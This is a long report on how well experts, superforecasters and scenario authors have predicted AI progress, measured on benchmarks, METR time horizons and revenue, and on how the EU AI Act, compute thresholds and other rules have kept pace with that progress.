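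The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, surveys a larger and more established group. It includes more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

In late 2025 the panel forecast AI scores on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five years earlier than the median expert expected, but the hard part had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025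 at 53%. Experts disagreed widely, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to finish 80% of the time by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

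Those experts expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it by 2028. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate on METR's newest tasks, they will grow from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours in about five months. The mistake was similar to the one on LiveCodeBench Pro. Todd, who is on the panel, admits to often guessing halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but progress continued at the faster rate.

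### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra placed third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. On 14 January 2026, she forecast what METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up recently, Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

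Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That was already half of what she had forecast for December, with ten months to go. On 5 March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The 12-hour figure was weak evidence by itself. Its 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, included both almost no progress since Opus 4.5 and a horizon well beyond the December forecast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker, who said that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to eight hours or 20. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a working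 browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

METR's later measurements support her decision to revise. On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours, which was her original 80th percentile. The model was released on 4 September, almost four months before the end of the year. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months after that release, it would reach about 85 hours at the end of December. On this rough estimate, the January median was too low by a factor of about 3.5, or six to seven months of progress, and the March guess was slightly too high.

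METR changed its tasks during the year, so nobody can score either forecast exactly. Cotra also wonders whether the measure will still make sense for jobs that take several weeks. People usually split such jobs into smaller pieces, and an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle much larger projects by splitting them too. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. A forecaster can therefore be right about progress but have chosen a measure that stops being useful before the deadline.

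### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, and it includes dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with what had happened by the end of 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, changes that the scenario expects to take 12 months would take about 18.

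The average combines very different results. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current revenue projected over a full year, was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace that the forecasters' model implied, but only 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

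The authors graded their own scenario, and the result depended on how they averaged. Averaging by category put actual progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging over single predictions put it at 75%. In August 2026, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70% to 90%. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but for September 2026 it was closer than most of the panels. Todd notes that it described the authors' single most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median forecasts.

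Their forecast dates then moved earlier as progress continued. One milestone they forecast is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. By August, his median was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

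A simple calculation in the August update shows how easily such dates can move. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers now, U the factor an automated coder would provide, and d the time in which the gain above 1 doubles:

waiting time = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

With Kokotajlo's estimates of u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months, the wait is about 21 months, until May 2028. If d is 3.5 months, a figure derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to November 2027. If AI speeds up programmers by only 20%, the upper end of the range derived from METR's trial, the date moves to May 2029. These inputs are uncertain, because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them and METR thinks its trial underestimated the speedup.

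In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues all now expect that in 2027 companies will have AI that they would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029.

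This was a large miss if the 1.7 figure is right, but it rests on METR's very uncertain estimates. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the August model was much less wrong than its authors concluded, and the November revision may have gone too far.

Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of bias. A forecaster who expects to bring a date forward next spring has a reason to do it now, so revisions should be about as likely to go either way. Kokotajlo's revisions in April, August and November all went in the same direction. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, and the same run of fast progress caused all of them.

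### Self-driving cars and other early promises

People who predicted self-driving cars made the opposite mistake. In 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began offering the public rides without a safety driver in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late.

Predictions of how common self-driving cars would become were much less accurate. In 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. By July 2026 its robotaxis had driven a total of 380,000 miles without a human supervisor.

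In 2010 two journalists, Timothy Lee and Ryan Avent, made a bet about self-driving cars. Lee, the more sceptical of the two, won when it came due in March 2026, though by then Waymo was already carrying passengers in driverless cars in several cities.

Some well-known predictions about other kinds of AI also came too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had judged five by September. Only one came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had considered almost impossible. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately picks the most prominent claims, so its results don't show how often forecasts fail in general. Todd also finds that AI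 company leaders have been too optimistic, but only slightly. Developments they expected in six months have usually taken six to 18.

### Do errors about deployment run the other way?

Forecasters seem to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how quickly AI will spread. But recent panels also underestimated some kinds of use:

| Question | Forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
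| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (LEAP) | 4% | 5.7% | too low |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion | too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 2% | 0.6% | too high |
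| Tesla robotaxis, 2020 (Musk) | over 1 million | none | too high |

Respondents underestimated revenue partly because they were given an outdated starting figure. The AI Digest gave them a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

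The forecasts that predicted change too soon were mostly about machines in the physical world or AI replacing whole jobs. A chatbot subscription requires no new vehicle or permit, so revenue can grow as fast as people sign up. Todd writes that most LEAP forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far there have been none. Fast revenue growth therefore doesn't mean that the wider effects will follow at the same speed.

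A forecast's accuracy may depend as much on who made it as on its subject. Brin, Zimmer and Musk were all promoting their own companies, while the panels had nothing to sell. Results outside AI suggest that self-interest isn't the whole explanation. Neither the superforecasters nor the experts in the 2022 tournament were selling machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, yet both groups were far too optimistic about how fast people would build them. Superforecasters expected the machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

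In Steinhardt's first contest, AI fell short of the forecast on only one benchmark, which tested whether software still works when someone tries to fool it. This suggests a further reason for the errors on self-driving. A car has to cope with rare and confusing situations, which forecasters can easily overlook when they extend a trend in average performance.

### From next year's score to the next twenty years

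Benchmark questions suit a forecasting contest because they have clear answers within a year or two. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such tightly defined questions don't reflect how messy real problems are. A regulator may want to know whether AI will weaken trust in elections or leave fewer young people in skilled work. Forecasts about that can't be scored until somebody chooses a measure, and different measures may give different answers.

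So far, accuracy on short-range questions has not helped identify the best long-range forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that organisers could score had almost no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean, and better benchmark forecasts won't settle that disagreement. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AI that could do all human work.

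Some long-range questions will provide little evidence about forecasters' accuracy, even once the answer is known. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. If he doesn't, the two forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the result will hardly favour either group. If he does, the result will favour the experts, who thought it nine times as likely. Unlike Steinhardt's contestants, who could learn from a mistake within a year, people forecasting the 2040s may never get the chance.

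The wording of one LEAP question has also drawn criticism. The institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) objects that even the "slow" scenario came close to human-level AI. Another problem is that a predicted share of votes is not the probability that the scenario will occur. A panellist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid progress" should answer 30%, however likely rapid progress is. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out.

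Policy can also make a forecast impossible to score. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can. If a government slows them down because of those dates, nobody will find out whether the dates were right. A regulator needs forecasts of what happens with a rule and without it, but only one of them can be checked against the outcome. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions like these among the problems that forecasting researchers still have to solve.

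## What has happened to rules written for an earlier generation of AI?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, four months before Steinhardt's forecasters made their first predictions of AI's maths scores, which were far too low. Many of the Act's rules still don't apply. The rules for AI that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers will start in December 2027, six years and seven months after the proposal.

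### A law built around intended purpose

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed other systems as high-risk if they were safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, or if their purpose was on a list that included hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. Makers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, check their training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Makers of chatbots would have to ensure that users knew they were dealing with a machine. Most other AI systems would face no new requirements.

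This approach suits narrow AI. Eye-screening software has one purpose, so its maker can tell which rules apply and what to test. GPT-3 had no single purpose. If a recruitment firm had built a CV sorter on it, the firm would have counted as the maker of a high-risk system and would have had to check training data it had never seen, while OpenAI, which had the data, would have had almost no duties.

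GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, almost a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission could already see that such models were possible, though few people then expected them to matter so much.

The list of purposes has aged fairly well. A rule on hiring still makes sense whether the software is a small classifier from 2021 or an agent running on GPT-6 Astra. The weak point was assuming that whoever trains a system also decides what it is for.

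### General-purpose models join the draft

EU governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired their talks in the Council, added an article on general-purpose AI that largely exempted it. In 2022 France proposed duties for such AI. The governments agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and left the Commission to work out the details of those duties later.

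The European Parliament's position of June 2023 went further and set duties for foundation models directly. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for them and asked for codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 with a separate chapter that regulates general-purpose models by capability instead of purpose, according to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

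Under that chapter, every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. A code of practice explaining how to comply was due in May 2025 but came out in July, three weeks before the duties began. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator from the day enforcement started. The Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier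 models that same day, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus and the dates now in force

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed postponing them. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, the start date would depend on when technical standards and other support tools were available, with a latest possible date.

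Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, and the final law, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The timetable is now as follows:

| Rules | Original start | Current start | Months since the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged | 45 |
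| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | 51 |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged | 63 |
| High-risk purposes, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

The law firm Steptoe's guide, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the Omnibus did not defer the duties for general-purpose models. So the chapter that legislators added late, for the newest kind of AI, is already in force, while the rules designed for narrow AI do not yet apply. Eye-screening software, a near-ideal fit for the 2021 approach, will be among the last products to come under the Act, though EU medical-device law already covers it.

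The high-risk rules start 16 months later than planned. If the time horizon of frontier models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 20-fold in that time. The delay matters less than this growth makes it seem, because duties to keep logs or check training data don't depend on how long a task the AI can finish.

The Omnibus also lets companies keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new requirements if they put it on the market before the start date and don't significantly change its design. A maker of X-ray software might go years without such a change, but a company whose product runs on a foundation model may switch to a new model every few months and could lose the exemption the first time it does.

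A ban added to the Act shows how legislators have adapted to general models. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and any other system where such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by calling its image generator an all-purpose tool. Whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on whether they match the state of the art, so the standard can rise without a new law.

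### Compute thresholds

Legislators also needed a way to identify the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Two American rules set the threshold ten times higher.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
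| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | The commerce secretary |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | The state legislature |

Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 53 adds a company-size test, so only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks.

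President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month. So as far as outsiders know, nobody released a model above the order's main threshold while it was in force. The order still had some effect, because companies had to report training runs they were planning.

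### More models cross the line each year

When negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in December 2023, only about four known models were above it, including GPT-4. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33, plus another 22 that may have been above it. Epoch also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above the threshold and found none, so the threshold separated large foundation models from narrow AI.

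According to one forecast, there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). The number of models above 10²⁵ rose from four to 33 in about 18 months, or about 19 a year. At that rate it would reach roughly 100 by the end of 2028, so the forecast's lower bound of 103 requires almost no acceleration.

Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive one about 80. Its published count stops in mid-2025, which is too early to test the projection. By then, Epoch had placed only Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 above that threshold.

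Even the low end of the forecast would give the Commission's 36 evaluators about three models each by 2028, though the actual workload would be smaller because some of these models will be obsolete and no longer on sale. Still, a threshold meant for a handful of exceptional models would cover a large part of the industry.

### The same compute buys more ability

The growing number of models suggests that the threshold is too low, but it may be too high, because better training methods now let a developer reach the ability of a 2023 frontier model with much less compute.

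A simple calculation shows how far apart these two pressures are. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest training runs has grown 4.6-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result in language halves every eight months. If both trends had continued from December 2023, the EU would have had to move its threshold like this:

| Years since the deal | To keep pace with the largest training runs | To keep catching the same ability |
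|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²³ |

After three years, the two aims call for thresholds more than 2,000 times apart. The exact gap is uncertain, since the eight-month figure has a wide margin of error and predates reasoning models, but no single threshold can serve both aims for long. A regulator who worries about abilities nobody has seen before should tie the threshold to the largest training runs. One who worries about a known danger, such as help with making a weapon, needs to tie it to that ability, and would soon have to regulate models that many small companies can afford to train.

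The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND rule, about a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on maths and programming tests. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably above the threshold.

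Reasoning models further weaken the link between training compute and capability, because they can improve an answer by using more compute after training. The EU and California count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards their thresholds, which captures part of what makes these models better. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing compute-threshold rules, found that none of them attaches a duty to the compute a model uses to answer. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured result, that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and samples many answers.

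The compute a model uses to answer requests would be hard to add to the threshold, because it varies with each request, whereas a developer knows how much compute it used for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests a threshold with two levels instead. The law would cover any model above 10²⁶ operations of pretraining, and also models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them to make good use of extra compute when answering. The paper also notes that the problem is limited, because many ways of using more compute on an answer stop helping beyond a certain point.

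Outsiders also can't easily check which models are above the Act's compute threshold. Many companies keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. In its tests, those estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, which is enough to put a model such as Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, on the wrong side of the threshold. The Act requires providers to tell the Commission when they cross the threshold, which avoids some of this difficulty but relies on them to count their compute honestly.

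### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses but defend thresholds as an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer can work out before training whether the law will apply, and small firms and makers of narrow AI can ignore it. Even *Beyond Training* calls thresholds a useful pre-screen, though it argues that they can't govern what happens after training.

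The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is more like an initial filter than a strict cutoff. A provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model below it based on the model's abilities and number of users. The Commission could therefore regulate a model like R1 as a systemic risk without changing the threshold, but only if its small staff takes on the extra work of examining models below it.

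The threshold has proved hard to change. In July 2025, experts who had helped write the code of practice asked the Commission to raise it, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt nearly every model on the mid-2025 list, including GPT-4.5 and both large models from the French company Mistral.

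The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave the other criteria for systemic risk lower priority. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change.

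The largest training runs are growing 4.6-fold a year, so a tenfold rise in the threshold would make up for only about 18 months of growth. The talks had already taken nine months, half of that time.

In the United States, the executive order's compute threshold stayed the same until Trump revoked the order. California's technology department must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether SB 53's definitions need updating, but any update would require the legislature to pass an amendment.

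A relative threshold would need fewer updates. If a law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, according to the forecast to 2028. But a developer might not know whether the law applied, because that would depend on what its rivals had trained. The threshold would also keep rising, so the law would stop covering models that had not become any less dangerous.

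### Faster rules, and narrower ones

China wrote rules for generative AI much faster. Its internet regulator published a draft in April 2023, took comments for a month, and issued the final measures with six other agencies in July. They took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT came out.

The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out illegal content, use lawful training data and label some kinds of output. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. The regulator softened the draft before it became final. For example, it dropped a requirement to retrain a model within three months to stop it repeating forbidden content, and it exempted AI that companies use only internally.

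China could move quickly partly because the agencies didn't need a legislative vote and could build on 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. They also left much of the detail for later. A technical document from February 2024 explained how companies should run the assessments, using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The measures don't depend on how capable a model is, so better models haven't made them obsolete. But they mainly cover the content AI services provide to the public, and include little about agents that break into computer networks.

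SB 53 also took effect fairly quickly, a year after its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced it in January 2025. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had gone much further. Large AI companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom later signed SB 53, which is weaker but uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

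US medical-device law, by contrast, lets companies get future changes approved in advance. A company that significantly alters an approved device normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but since December 2022 it has been able to include a plan for future changes in its first application. The plan describes each change, how the company will make and test it, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without asking again.

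For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to retrain it for a second type of camera. The plan could require the maker to test the new version on a fixed set of photographs and release it only if it catches at least as many cases of disease as the old one. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale.

The FDA took more than five and a half years to set this up. It raised the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019 and issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Manufacturers no longer have to wait for the regulator when an update follows an approved plan.

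This would be hard to copy for foundation models. A plan works because the device keeps the same purpose and the maker knows what a bad result looks like. The developer of a general model can promise to repeat certain safety tests on each new version, but can't list changes in ability that it doesn't foresee.

### How much of the delay came from poor foresight?

Hardly any of the EU's delay comes from surprise at foundation models. The 79 months between the proposal and the rules for high-risk purposes divide roughly like this:

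| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Proposal to the governments' position, December 2022 | 19½ |
| Governments' position to the deal, December 2023 | 12 |
| Deal to entry into force, August 2024 | 8 |
| Planned time for companies and authorities to prepare | 24 |
| Postponement by the Omnibus | 16 |

ChatGPT came out six days before the first stage ended, so it can't have slowed that stage down. Negotiators argued over foundation models in the second stage, but they were also arguing about police use of facial recognition. Even if the dispute over foundation models accounted for all 12 months of that stage, that would be about 15% of the total.

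Poor foresight did more harm to the content of the rules. The Commission left general-purpose models out, so legislators had to add a chapter on them during negotiations. They chose a compute threshold that fitted the models of 2023, and 19 months later some of the experts helping to apply the law wanted to change it. If legislators had forecast how quickly training compute would grow, they might have set a rising threshold from the start.

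Late standards account for much more of the postponement. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Some countries were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. The Omnibus gives both delays as reasons for the new dates.

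These delays didn't force the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, because standards are optional. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply, but it can also show compliance in other ways. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead without any standards, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for high-risk systems and accepted higher costs and more legal uncertainty, so the postponement was partly a political choice.

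It is harder to judge how much lobbying influenced that choice. The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that Amnesty International called the wider Digital Omnibus an unprecedented rollback of digital protections that served business interests. But that package also included changes to privacy law, which are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Critics who wanted a wider forum for civil society complained that consultation on the AI part had mostly involved a small group dominated by industry, according to a later issue of the newsletter. That shows companies had better access than others, but not that the dates would have been different without their involvement. Industry experts also do much of the standards writing, so slow standards and industry influence are partly overlapping explanations.

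Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. On this view, the EU has postponed the burden on companies until 2027 without reducing it much.

The Omnibus went from proposal to law in about eight months, while the original Act took 39. It was a much smaller law, and legislators separated it from the rest of the digital package so that it would pass before the August deadline. When a change is narrow and most governments want to avoid an approaching deadline, the EU can legislate much faster than it did for the AI Act.

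## How can forecasts help decide when to regulate?

A regulator can afford to wait for evidence of harm if AI will take longer to become dangerous than the rule will take to make. If some measure of ability doubles every d months, the time it needs to grow by a factor of F is:

t = d × log₂ F

In the hypothetical example below, a serious harm becomes possible once AI can finish tasks ten times as long as those it can finish today, and a binding rule takes 24 months to make. A tenfold increase in task length takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings.

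| Doubling time | Where it was measured | Months to a tenfold rise | A rule begun today would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Frontier models on METR's newest tasks | 12 | 12 months late |
| 7 months | Frontier models, 2019 to early 2025 | 23 | less than a month late |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving software, July 2025 | 66 | 42 months early |

At the 3.6-month pace, the regulator needed to start work a year ago, whereas a regulator of driving software could watch for three and a half years before starting.

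These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Nobody knows whether any particular harm begins at a tenfold rise in time horizon, and any of these trends could slow or stop.

An error of one month in the doubling time moves the forecast date by 3.3 months. The error matters most near the break-even point, which is a doubling time of 7.2 months if the lead time is 24 months. If the true doubling time is six months instead of seven, the rule would be four months late, and if it is nine, the rule would be six months early. Even if the true doubling time were twice the 3.6-month figure, the regulator would only just be on time. Tesla's doubling time may now be under a year, which would cut the wait from 66 months to about 40 but still leave 16 months to spare.

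Errors about the dangerous level matter as much as errors about the trend, and more data on the trend can't correct them. With a seven-month doubling time, a harm that needs a threefold rise is 11 months away, while one that needs a thirtyfold rise is 34 months away.

Governments have more control over the lead time. China's measures on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT came out, which would be fast enough even with a doubling time of 3.6 months. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 51 months after the first proposal, which is too slow for any doubling time below about 15 months.

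### What each kind of forecast can answer

Trend data can give a doubling time, but a regulator also needs to know how likely a harm is and what a rule would change. Those questions call for different methods, and the ranges below are rough.

| Method | Question it suits | Range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | When will a measured ability reach a given level? | 1 to 2 years | Misses changes of pace |
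| Expert panel | How likely is something that has no trend line? | 1 to 5 years | Experts can share a blind spot |
| Tournament or market | How likely is a precisely defined event? | up to 2 years | Needs a clear answer soon |
| Scenario | Would our plans work if this happened? | any | Gives no probability |
| Economic model | If AI can do this work, what happens to output and jobs? | 5 to 10 years | Depends on assumptions about adoption |
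| AI forecaster | The same as a tournament, but for thousands of questions | days to months | Little record on distant events |

Extending a trend takes little work, and in the 2022 forecasting tournament it beat most individual forecasters. Epoch AI does this with its capability index but calls the result a "naive forecast". A forecaster who extended that index in April 2024 would have expected a gain of about 16 points over two years. Epoch AI later found that the pace had almost doubled that month, so the index gained about 30 points and reached the forecast level about a year early.

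An expert panel can consider questions that no chart covers, such as whether a hospital would trust a model's advice. Its disagreements are also useful because they can show when the median forecast is a poor basis for a plan. If a quarter of the panel expects a harm within two years and another quarter expects it after 2040, the regulator needs a plan that works reasonably well in both cases.

Prediction markets turn forecasts into prices. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. These prices are less reliable for distant events because traders have to tie up their money for years. At 5% interest, a dollar due in 14 years is worth about 50 cents today, so traders gain little by correcting a wrong price.

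A regulator might also use a prediction market to estimate how likely an accident is with a proposed rule and without it. But comparing the two estimates can be misleading, because governments often pass strict rules after something has gone wrong. Traders may therefore expect more accidents if the rule passes, even if the rule prevents some.

Scenarios such as *AI 2027* are more useful for testing a plan than for predicting when events will happen. An agency can go through the scenario month by month and ask when it would first have learned of each development and what it could legally have done. This can reveal powers the agency would need but lacks, whether or not the scenario comes true.

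Economic models can estimate the effects of AI's abilities, but they need a rate of adoption as an input. The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will affect 4.6% of work within ten years and cut the cost of that work by 14.4% on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. If AI affected 20% of work with the same saving, the gain would be 2.9%. The model is therefore useful for working out what a forecast of adoption implies, but not for judging which forecast is right.

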